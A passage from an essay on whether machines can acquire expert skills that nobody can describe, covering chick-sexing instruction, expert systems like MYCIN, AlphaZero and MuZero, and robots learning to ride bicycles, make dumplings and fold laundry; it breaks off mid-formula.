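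People who design a course around careful interviews with experts may also organise it better, and that alone might explain why the training worked. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* notes that earlier studies did not separate the effect of better organisation from that of the experts' information. It compared the content of lessons from both arms of an experiment and found that more specific information accounted for more of the benefit than the way the designers presented it. This is good evidence that the experts' missing knowledge was useful once it was put into words.

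*Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* reports that in hip replacement, training with cognitive task analysis led to shorter procedures, fewer errors and more accurate placement of the artificial socket. Students still need practice even with better instruction, because a student who knows every decision in a cricothyrotomy still has to learn how hard to press the scalpel.

### Chick sexing

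Philosophers and psychologists have long cited chick sexing as a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but the comb that distinguishes males does not appear until a month after hatching. A professional sexer opens the vent under a day-old chick's tail and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

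Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to work out what expert chick sexers were seeing. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 published pictures. They noticed that a bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched this difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live chicks while an expert checked their answers.

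Biederman and Shiffrar then wrote a one-page sheet instructing readers to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look for a bump between the ends of the lobes or just above them. They described a male's bump as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Reading the sheet took about a minute.

The novices, students and faculty members at two universities, judged the 18 pictures once, knowing that half showed males. Those at one university then read the sheet and judged the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals judged the same pictures. Because the pictures over-represented rare and difficult types, Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated how each group would have scored if each type had appeared as often as it does in commercial flocks.

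| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score with types in natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices at the other university, who had no instruction, fell from 59.0% to 54.1% on their second attempt, so seeing the pictures twice does not explain the gain. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between their scores on individual pictures and the professionals' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The correlation between two random halves of the professional group was only 0.57. This suggests that the instructed novices were using much the same visual information as the experts.

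Professionals normally work with live chicks and can change the pressure of their fingers to see how an ambiguous bump responds, so the novices' results on pictures do not mean they became better sexers than the professionals in a minute. One picture made a female's concave bump look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. Five is a small sample, and Biederman and Shiffrar did not assign the novices to groups at random. They also found the rule by studying the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so it might fit those pictures better than new ones. Carlson's agreement makes this less worrying, but a second set of pictures would have been a stronger test.

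The more important gap is between 89.8% and the 99.4% that the professionals reported as their best performance on the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. With an accuracy of *p*, the pay in cents for 1,000 chicks is

1,000 × (*p* − 35(1 − *p*))

A chick sexer had to be right more than 35 times in 36, or about 97.2% of the time, to earn anything. At 99.4% accuracy, a sexer earned $7.84. The instructed novices would have lost $26.72 if they had matched their expected score of 89.8% on live chicks.

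The professionals estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, a level that would still have cost them $8 per 1,000 chicks at that hatchery. Reaching their best performance took an average of 3.3 years by their estimate, at about a million chicks a year. This is how the weak limit would look in practice, since the description took a minute to read but most of the skill's commercial value lay in the last few percentage points of accuracy.

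Some of that practice may have been avoidable. Several sexers said they spent the later years learning rare types, for which the simple contrast is hard to see. Two of the rare male types together made up 0.58% of the males in a sample of commercial chicks, so someone sorting 1,000 chicks an hour, about half of them male, would see about three of these an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of labelled pictures would let trainees study such cases side by side. They also doubt that their novices could have immediately matched the professionals on the job, which takes dexterous fingers and a sensitive touch as well as a trained eye.

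### Where a description was enough

Biederman and Shiffrar's explanation for their result suggests which other skills might be taught with a short description. A convex bump looks convex from almost any angle, and people easily tell convex from concave. They are slower and less accurate at judging how long or how strongly curved something is. A novice can therefore use a difference in basic shape as soon as someone tells her where to look. The same approach works for the seven tanks in one of their examples, where a tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact if the back of its turret is completely curved, without notches.

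Without such a contrast, people have to weigh several cues at once or compare what they see with remembered examples. The baker's judgment of dough with her thumb seems closer to this case, because elasticity is a matter of degree. That makes the skill hard for her to teach a novice, but not necessarily hard for a machine to match, since instruments are often good at measuring amounts.

Surgeons could also state the decisions they had left out, at least those that interviews recovered. For movements, instructions were not enough. H.M. needed practice to trace the star smoothly even though he had instructions in front of him every day, and a minute's reading could not have taught anyone to hold a chick. None of these experiments tested whether a fuller description of a movement could have replaced the practice, and for people it probably could not. A machine might need less practice if its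 motors already follow commands precisely, as with the rotated cursor.

In several of these cases, someone other than the expert produced the useful description. Two psychologists put into words what Carlson had been seeing for 50 years, and interviewers drew out decisions that surgeons had stopped noticing. A language model has since done something similar for experts' replies to students' mistakes. Premise 1 is often true of an expert who is working alone or answering a general question. But it supports the strong limit only if it holds no matter who questions the expert or how they study the expert's work, and none of these experiments shows that it does.

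## Programs built from experts' rules, and game programs that learned by playing

Premise 2 of the argument for a limit, that a planner can use only what somebody has stated to it, fairly describes most AI planners and advisers from the 1960s to the 1980s. Their record shows how much a machine can do with statements alone. Early game programs also fitted the premise, but by 2017 a program that started with little more than the rules of Go had become better at the game than any person.

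### An action as a list of facts

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to find its way around and push objects into place. The planner's world model is a set of statements in formal logic, such as AT(box, *b*), which means that the box is at place *b*. Each action has preconditions that must be true before the robot can perform it, a delete list of statements that may stop being true afterward, and an add list of statements that become true.

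In this style, an engineer might describe baking a piece of dough *x* as follows:

- Preconditions: DOUGH(*x*), READY(*x*), IN(*x*, oven), HOT(oven)
- Delete list: DOUGH(*x*), READY(*x*)
- Add list: LOAF(*x*)

If the goal is LOAF(*x*), the planner searches for an action with LOAF on its add list and finds baking. Any precondition that does not yet hold becomes a new goal. Suppose resting adds READY(*x*) but requires KNEADED(*x*), which kneading adds. The resulting plan is to knead the dough, rest it, put it in a hot oven, and bake it.

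STRIPS treats everything the lists leave out as unchanged. An earlier system needed a separate statement for each thing an action did not change, such as that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. The new convention saved a lot of work but made omissions easy to miss. If the engineer forgets to add HOT(tin) to the effects of baking, the robot may pick up the tin as though it were cold. Any baker could have told her the tin would be hot, so this would be relational tacit knowledge.

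READY(*x*) is a harder case. The planner counts the dough as ready after a rest only because READY is on the add list for resting. The baker checks the real dough with her thumb, but a robot would need a routine that turns sensor readings into "true" or "false". Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished the description of an action from the routine that moves the robot, so the pushes and folds of kneading would be in a program that the planner never examines. STRIPS could put the steps in order, but people had to supply the routines for perception and movement.

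Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that researchers in automatic planning focused on this simple formulation for many years, often using the representation and reasoning methods from STRIPS.

### Rules from interviews

Expert systems gave advice by applying if-then rules. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, and ran the program on real cases. When the program got a case wrong, the specialist explained what was missing and the engineer changed the rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. Writing a program to apply the rules was fairly easy, but getting the rules out of people was slow. The research on surgeons suggests that this was partly because experts leave out many of their decisions when they describe their work freely.

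MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules stated roughly that if a bacterium takes up the Gram stain, is round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

A second rule with a certainty of 0.4 would therefore raise 0.7 to 0.82. The specialists had to supply these weights as well as the rules, so they put numbers on judgements they normally made without any.

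In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these recommendations and the treatment each patient had actually received. They did not know who had prescribed which treatment, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

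| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight raters | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
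| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The study shows that a program running on written rules could perform at the level of specialists, though MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member, two ratings out of 80, was too small to show that it was better than all of them. This is a problem for the Dreyfus brothers' view that such a program will perform like a learner, because the actual learner in the study did much worse. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's performance partly to its detailed knowledge, which came from specialists and hundreds of medical records, and partly to its never overlooking a rare disease. Pooling specialists' rules may therefore make up for some of what any one expert leaves out.

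But physicians had done much of the work before MYCIN started, by examining the patients, ordering the tests and deciding what to write down. The study tested only the choice of treatment, and Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Companies built many other expert systems in the 1980s, but somebody had to keep revising the rules as products and procedures changed, and enthusiasm had faded by the end of the decade. This history fits the weak limit better than the strong one, because written rules worked well on some expert tasks but took a lot of work to collect and maintain.

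### Pengi

Other researchers doubted that machines needed plans at all. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) argued that people continually decide what to do now, and that this improvisation comes before any planning. Their program, Pengi, played a video game called Pengo, in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Both the penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Pengi played without making plans or keeping an explicit model of the world.

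Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, illustrated the approach with a simpler program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. It finds the bottom block of the stack, looks for a spare block with the same letter, clears away anything on top of the spare, and puts it in place. Then it moves up one block and repeats. It keeps track of only a few marked positions. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead can handle all of them with a circuit of 152 logic gates.

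Blockhead's simulated vision reads the blocks' positions directly from the program's data, so it does not have to perceive real blocks. Chapman also admitted that Pengi worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and failed in some new situations. He saw these as faults of the program and hoped that later systems would acquire skills by practice. Pengi is good evidence that some apparently planned behaviour needs no planner, but it does not contradict premise 2, because its designers built in its skill by hand and it could not acquire more.

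### What Dreyfus said about chess

In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He was replying to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. People often misremember him as having said that computers would never play good chess. He was right about the programs of the time, but his statement was out of date by 1967, when he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT.

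His more lasting claim was that strong human players first see which part of a position matters and only then calculate. He thought programs had no counterpart to this first step. His 1986 claim that a program following a master's rules would play like a learner rests on the same idea.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Grandmasters had helped IBM's engineers choose what the program should value in a position, and special chips let it examine around 200 million positions a second. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) attributes the superhuman strength of early chess engines to this kind of computing capacity.

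Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, which refuted the strong limit for that goal. Even if grandmasters rely on a way of seeing that they cannot explain, a machine can win without it, so premise 3 is false for that goal. The match did not refute Dreyfus's description of how grandmasters think, since Deep Blue worked differently. It also did not show that a master's rules alone are enough, because Deep Blue needed an enormous search to use its rules.

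The same method did not work for Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Programmers also had no good formula for telling who was ahead in the middle of a Go game.

### How AlphaZero combines judgement with search

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It first learned from records of expert human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. According to *truth from zero* (2017), the program's only inputs were the rules of Go and some symmetries of the board. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

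A neural network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess about where to look. The other is a value *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates how likely the player is to win. A search then uses the rules of the game to try out sequences of moves. At each position along a sequence, it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

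*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and *P*(*s*, *a*) is the network's probability for the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from the position, and *c* sets the weight given to exploring.

Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position and *c* = 1. Move A has *Q* = 0.20, *P* = 0.5 and 79 tries, so its total is 0.20 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.26. Move B has *Q* = 0.15, *P* = 0.1 and only four tries, so its total is 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.35. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average so far. If that try leads to a position with a value of −0.6, B's average falls to 0 and its total to about 0.17, and the search goes back to A or another move.

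In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these tries for each move and usually played one of the moves it had tried most. At the end of the game, it adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for a move, and *π*(*a*) is the share of the search spent on that move. (A further small term discourages large weights.) The first part improves the network's evaluation of positions, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to the results of the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger. Google DeepMind (2017) describes the program as becoming its own teacher.

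The second part is imitation learning with the program's own search as the expert. The program trains on positions from its own games, so the training resembles DAgger, in which a baker would correct dough the learner had made. But no human has to give the corrections here, because the search can find a better move by looking ahead.

According to *truth from zero*, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined far fewer positions a second than Stockfish did, because its network directed it to the promising ones. In 1989, Chapman had dismissed the idea of coupling a planner to a fast reactive system, because he thought planning took too much computation and reactive systems were too short-sighted for the combination to be useful. AlphaZero succeeded with a fairly similar combination.

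### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues also tested the network alone, by having it play the move it gave the highest probability. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone rated 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds of search per move, rated 5,185.

The network was rated 3,055, only slightly weaker than the first published AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion. The network can therefore play at a high level without looking ahead, much as Dreyfus described experts doing. Search adds 2,130 points. If the rating scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

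The two ratings do not completely separate judgement from planning, because the network learned some of its judgement from the results of earlier searches. Search also depends on judgement. At the start of training, the program used the same search procedure with random network weights, and it played at random.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Copying experts would have been a worse way to build a program that wins, even if it captured more of their tacit knowledge.

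AlphaGo Zero learned some of what human players do, including standard sequences of corner moves, but later favoured variations that were new to people. In chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about these early, because a teacher can explain them in a minute. Leaving out knowledge that people can put into words slowed learning here, as Kambhampati's complaint about ignoring explicit knowledge would suggest.

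### MuZero

AlphaZero still relied on a perfect world model, because its programmers had given it the rules. DeepMind's MuZero, which the company introduced in 2019, learned a world model as well. It uses three learned functions:

- *h* turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers (*s*₀).
- *g* takes a list *s*ₖ and a possible action, and predicts the next list *s*ₖ₊₁ and any immediate score.
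- *f* takes a list and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search works much as before, but it moves from one list of numbers to the next instead of applying the rules to a board. During training, MuZero replays short stretches of real games through *g* and adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the scores, results and search choices that followed. The numbers only have to contain what is useful for predicting these things and don't have to describe the board.

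MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go and did very well on a set of Atari video games. This suggests that nobody would have to name elasticity or define READY for the bread planner. It could work out its own numerical measures from pressure readings, if the sensors recorded enough and somebody scored the loaves.

A learned model can still be wrong, and the bound on its errors grows quickly with the length of the task. In Go, MuZero's search remained useful when it had much more time than in training. Extra search helped less in the Atari games, which DeepMind's researchers suggested might be due to errors in the learned model. MuZero also had to play real games to learn, and the game software determined which moves were legal and who had won.

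### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero played well but could not explain its moves, so its designers were in much the same position as someone questioning the baker. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of the program's knowledge and teach it to people.

They started by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each concept, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal activity that satisfied

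*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activity for the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity for a rejected one. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line throughout. They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero by means of examples, and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

The researchers then tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players received no names or descriptions for the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. (The second total counts the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 16, which matches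 the reported improvement of 6 percentage points, although the published table lists 7 out of 15.) All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move left a weakness near the king, which let White give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. Schut and colleagues explain this example in words but warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole concept.

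Schut and colleagues had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, though they did make this kind of comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. They acknowledge that, without such a group, the human results may partly reflect players learning to look for strange moves in general. They call the experiment a proof of concept because it involved only four people. It is still useful evidence that an expert can acquire skill from a machine through examples, with no written description.

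Go players seem to learn from AI in a similar way. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Kim, 2026), one top player said that studying AI's moves was more about developing "a gut feeling" than reasoning through each one.

### Why games are a favourable case

AlphaGo Zero is a direct counterexample to premise 2, because nobody had told it most of what it learned to use. But games have three advantages over a bakery.

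The first is an exact score. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program can score millions of its own games without consulting anyone. There is no such rule for judging a loaf of bread. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in training. If a baker took one minute to taste and score each loaf, that many loaves would take her 55 years without a break.

A game program can also have a perfect simulator, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. Nilsson and Fikes noted in 1970 that a simple table or list is usually enough to represent a puzzle or game, while a robot needs a large number of facts about its surroundings. MuZero relaxes the requirement for a perfect simulator, but it learned from game software that behaved the same way every time it ran, whereas a baker's dough can change with a new sack of flour.

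Finally, a program can practice a game quickly and without using up materials. AlphaGo Zero completed its 29 million games in about 40 days. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years. Baking 29 million loaves, with half a kilogram of flour in each, would use about 14,500 tonnes of flour. A planner for baking might need far fewer attempts, especially if it started by copying a baker, but the game results do not show how many.

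Even within games, programs trained this way can have gaps. Schut and colleagues cite evidence that carefully chosen changes to a position can mislead programs like AlphaZero. AlphaZero was also trained on one game at a time, whereas researchers can give a language model the rules of an unfamiliar game and ask it to play immediately.

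## Robots that learn manual skills

A robot that folds cloth or shapes dough has to practise with real objects or in an imperfect simulation, so it has few of a game program's advantages. Robots are therefore a harder test of whether a machine can acquire a bodily skill that nobody can fully describe, and they give some idea of how much practice this takes.

### Learning to ride a bicycle

Polanyi's cyclist keeps her balance by following a rule that she does not know. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle without giving it the rule, and then to ride the bicycle to a particular place. The second task was harder because the program had to balance and find its way at the same time, so they used shaping, a method from behavioural psychology that also rewards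 steps toward the goal.

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task in more detail. At each moment the program received five measurements: the angle of the handlebars, the angle of the bicycle's lean, how fast each angle was changing, and the acceleration of the lean. It had nine possible actions, each combining a twist of the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. Its score was −1 if the bicycle fell and 0 otherwise. To succeed, it had to stay upright for 1,000 seconds and cover 2.8 km, a speed of about 10 km/h.

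A score that comes only with a fall does not show which earlier action caused it. The program worked this out with a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), one for each combination of state *s* and action *a*. After each step it changed the entry it had just used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.5 × [*r* + 0.99 *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the score for the step, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. Suppose that every entry starts at 0 and that twisting the handlebars left in a certain state leads straight to a fall. That entry becomes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. If the program later gets into the same state and twists left again, the entry for the action that brought it there becomes 0.5 × 0.99 × (−0.5), or about −0.25. The negative values spread back in this way until the program avoids dangerous angles well before it would fall. (The real program also corrected several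 earlier entries at once, which speeds this up.)

The finished table contains no formula that relates lean, speed and curvature. The program learned in about half the time when it could also form habits, which meant it became more likely to follow one action with another if that pair had been rewarded before. Randløv suggests that a fixed sequence of actions may be useful in an emergency, when the program should ignore where the bicycle is heading and just keep it from falling. Steering alone may be enough for balance, since several simple controllers that Cook (2004) tried on a simulated bicycle used only the handlebars.

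A simulated bicycle cannot break, and the program can read its lean exactly. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, has since built a real robotic bicycle. Its video *Stunting with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the robot riding, jumping and balancing on the spot. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The robot weighs 23.5 kg and consists of a child's bicycle frame with a heavy upper body that motors can move quickly, much as a stunt rider shifts her weight. It has no gyroscope or flywheel to hold it up.

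The robot learned in simulation, without demonstrations. Engineers defined a score for each kind of behaviour, and an attempt ended if the robot exceeded one of its physical limits, so it lost the points it could still have earned. The simulation also varied the robot's physical properties and added errors to its sensor readings, so that the policies would not depend on one exact version of the machine. The policies then worked on the real robot without further training. It can ride forward and backward, reach 8 metres per second (29 km/h), hop on its rear wheel and jump onto a table one metre high. It turns on the spot by repeatedly lifting its front wheel and stepping it sideways, a technique nobody had designed.

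In one test, the robot jumped onto the table and off the other side 15 times in a row. This gives only a rough estimate of its reliability, because a robot that failed 18% of the time would still complete all 15 jumps in about one in 20 such tests. Its path varied most just after it dropped off the table, since impacts are hard to simulate and make it harder for the robot to estimate its own motion. Cameras around the laboratory tracked its position during the reported experiments, although Bokser and colleagues say it has also operated in the field with only its own sensors. They compare its speed with that of other robots, not with a cyclist's.

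The strong limit is therefore false for balancing a bicycle. Engineers used the physics, which Polanyi thought was of little use to a rider, to build a simulation in which the robot could fall as often as necessary. Nobody had to tell the robot how to balance. This approach depends on physics that engineers can simulate well, and soft materials are harder to simulate.

### Making dumplings

*RoboCook* (2023) describes a robot that learned how dough changes shape by practising on real dough. Cameras record the surface as a cloud of points, and a neural network predicts where the points will move when a tool presses on them. The network uses the surrounding points to predict each point's movement, since pushing one part of the dough drags the neighbouring parts along. The robot needed only about 20 minutes of practice data for each tool.

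The robot makes a dumpling in nine steps. It cuts off the right amount of dough, pinches it into a regular shape, presses it and rolls it flat. It then cuts out a circle, removes the scraps, lays the circle on a mould, adds the filling, and closes and reopens the mould. When the researchers disturbed the dough partway through, the robot still finished the dumpling. A robot following a fixed sequence of movements would probably have failed, because its later movements would no longer have fitted the dough.

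RoboCook is the closest real counterpart to the toy bread planner, and it learned its world model from practice instead of a baker's explanation. But the target for each step is a shape, which a camera can capture. A baker uses her thumb to feel how elastic the dough is, and two pieces that look alike can differ a lot in elasticity. RoboCook also does not have to knead the dough until it is ready. A mould forms the shape that a cook would make with her fingers, so part of the skill is built into the equipment, as it was with the Home Bakery.

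### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

Physical Intelligence, an American company, trains robot models that can each learn many tasks. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) explains how one of these models learned to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The model receives pictures from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and an instruction in words, then produces short runs of movements for two arms at 50 commands a second. The company built it by adding a smaller network for movement to a network with four billion adjustable weights that had already trained on pictures and text.

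The training works roughly as follows:

1. The model learns to imitate tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which cover many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then trains on demonstrations of the particular task.
2. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to prevent or repair a mistake.
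3. A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many more steps the robot will need to finish.
4. The program labels an action as good if it brought the robot closer to finishing by more than a set amount. It labels every human correction as good.
5. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, and receives the labels as an extra input. When the robot later performs the task, the policy always receives the label "good".
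6. The robot makes new attempts with the improved policy, and the process repeats from step 2.

The label in step 4 comes from a quantity called the advantage. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large number of points, so the value *V* of a state is minus the number of steps the robot is expected to need from there. For an action and the *N* steps that follow it, the advantage is

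*A* = −*N* + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that finishing a shirt will take another 100 steps. If it predicts 70 more after the next ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If instead a sleeve slips out of the gripper during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40. The policy can learn to avoid that grip without anyone explaining what was wrong with it.

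Step 2 includes a form of DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts. Amin and colleagues did not expect these corrections to fix everything on a real robot, although in theory they can be enough. Taking over interrupts the task, and even experts do not correct consistently or improve subtle things like speed. The corrections therefore mainly removed large mistakes, and the robot refined the details through its own practice.

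Amin and colleagues give the amount of practice for three of the tests:

| Task | Time allowed | Practice after the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts taken from a basket | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | More than 90% success; 50% more items folded per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |
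| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections | About 90% success at both folding and labelling; twice as many boxes per hour |

The robot also made a double espresso within 200 seconds more than 90% of the time. It did less well when the laundry included many kinds of clothing, which Amin and colleagues tested by having it fold button-up shirts within 500 seconds. On both tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Most failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time.

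A person can fold a T-shirt much faster, in well under a minute. Amin and colleagues describe reaching human speed and reliability as a major challenge.

The 1,920 attempts at the boxes, each lasting at most 600 seconds, would take no more than 320 hours of robot time. The demonstrations took far longer. Even 20,000 hours of them would occupy one person for ten years at 2,000 hours a year, though the company can use them for many tasks. The method therefore fits the weak limit, because the robot acquired skills that nobody had written down, but only after people had shown it a great deal.

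### New tasks and a new robot

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that performed about as well as the specialised models without separate practice on each task. It also trained on failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations, with notes on each attempt's speed, its quality as rated from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality records could make a model trained without these notes worse, while a model trained with them kept improving.

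Ai and colleagues also found that words were sometimes not enough to describe what they wanted, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt. They gave the robot a separate world model that generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the policy moves the robot to match it. The world model generates a new picture at least every four seconds. At least for the machine, a picture can replace a description that nobody can write, much as an expert may point at something she finds hard to describe.

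Ai and colleagues had the model fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms that had never been used for laundry in its training. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The operators who gave the demonstrations on smaller robots often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper. With the larger arms, the model used a vertical grip that suited them better, so it was not simply copying the movements it had seen.

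The result is less impressive than "as good as human experts" might suggest, because the operators were controlling unfamiliar robot arms with simple two-fingered grippers. Any of them could presumably have folded the shirt much better by hand. The experiment shows that the model could transfer its skill to a new machine about as well as experienced operators could, but it does not compare the robot with people folding by hand.

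The model could also learn longer tasks from spoken instructions. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just asked to, because the job takes up to five minutes and has several stages. It did much better when a person talked it through steps such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato. Ai and colleagues then trained another network on these instructions to give them in the person's place, and the robot performed five new tasks about as well as it had with a person instructing it. Ryle's regress implies that instructions help only a learner who can already carry out the steps. Once π0.7 had learned to grasp and open things by practice, new instructions were an easy way to extend what it could do.

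The model's success rates often exceeded 90% on tasks in the training data but were between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. If a robot has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each task, it will complete five in a row about 33% of the time. At 60%, this falls to about 8%. Ai and colleagues also tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions considerably better than earlier models. The researchers caution that their data set is so large and varied that they cannot be sure which tasks are new to the model.

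### A planner that learns from video

π\*0.6 is mainly a learned policy, because it does not compare the predicted results of several possible movements before it acts. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, is a planner in the sense used here. It first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Part of each clip was hidden, and the network learned to predict that part. It predicted a list of numbers that summarised the missing part, not the individual pixels, so it did not have to reproduce every detail of the scene.

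The researchers then kept this network fixed and trained a second one to predict how a robot's actions would change the numbers. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, this took fewer than 62 hours of robot video, and nobody had to label it. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. If *z* is the summary of the present scene, *z*\* the summary of the goal picture and *F* the learned world model, the planner searches for actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that make

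|*F*(*z*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) − *z*\*|

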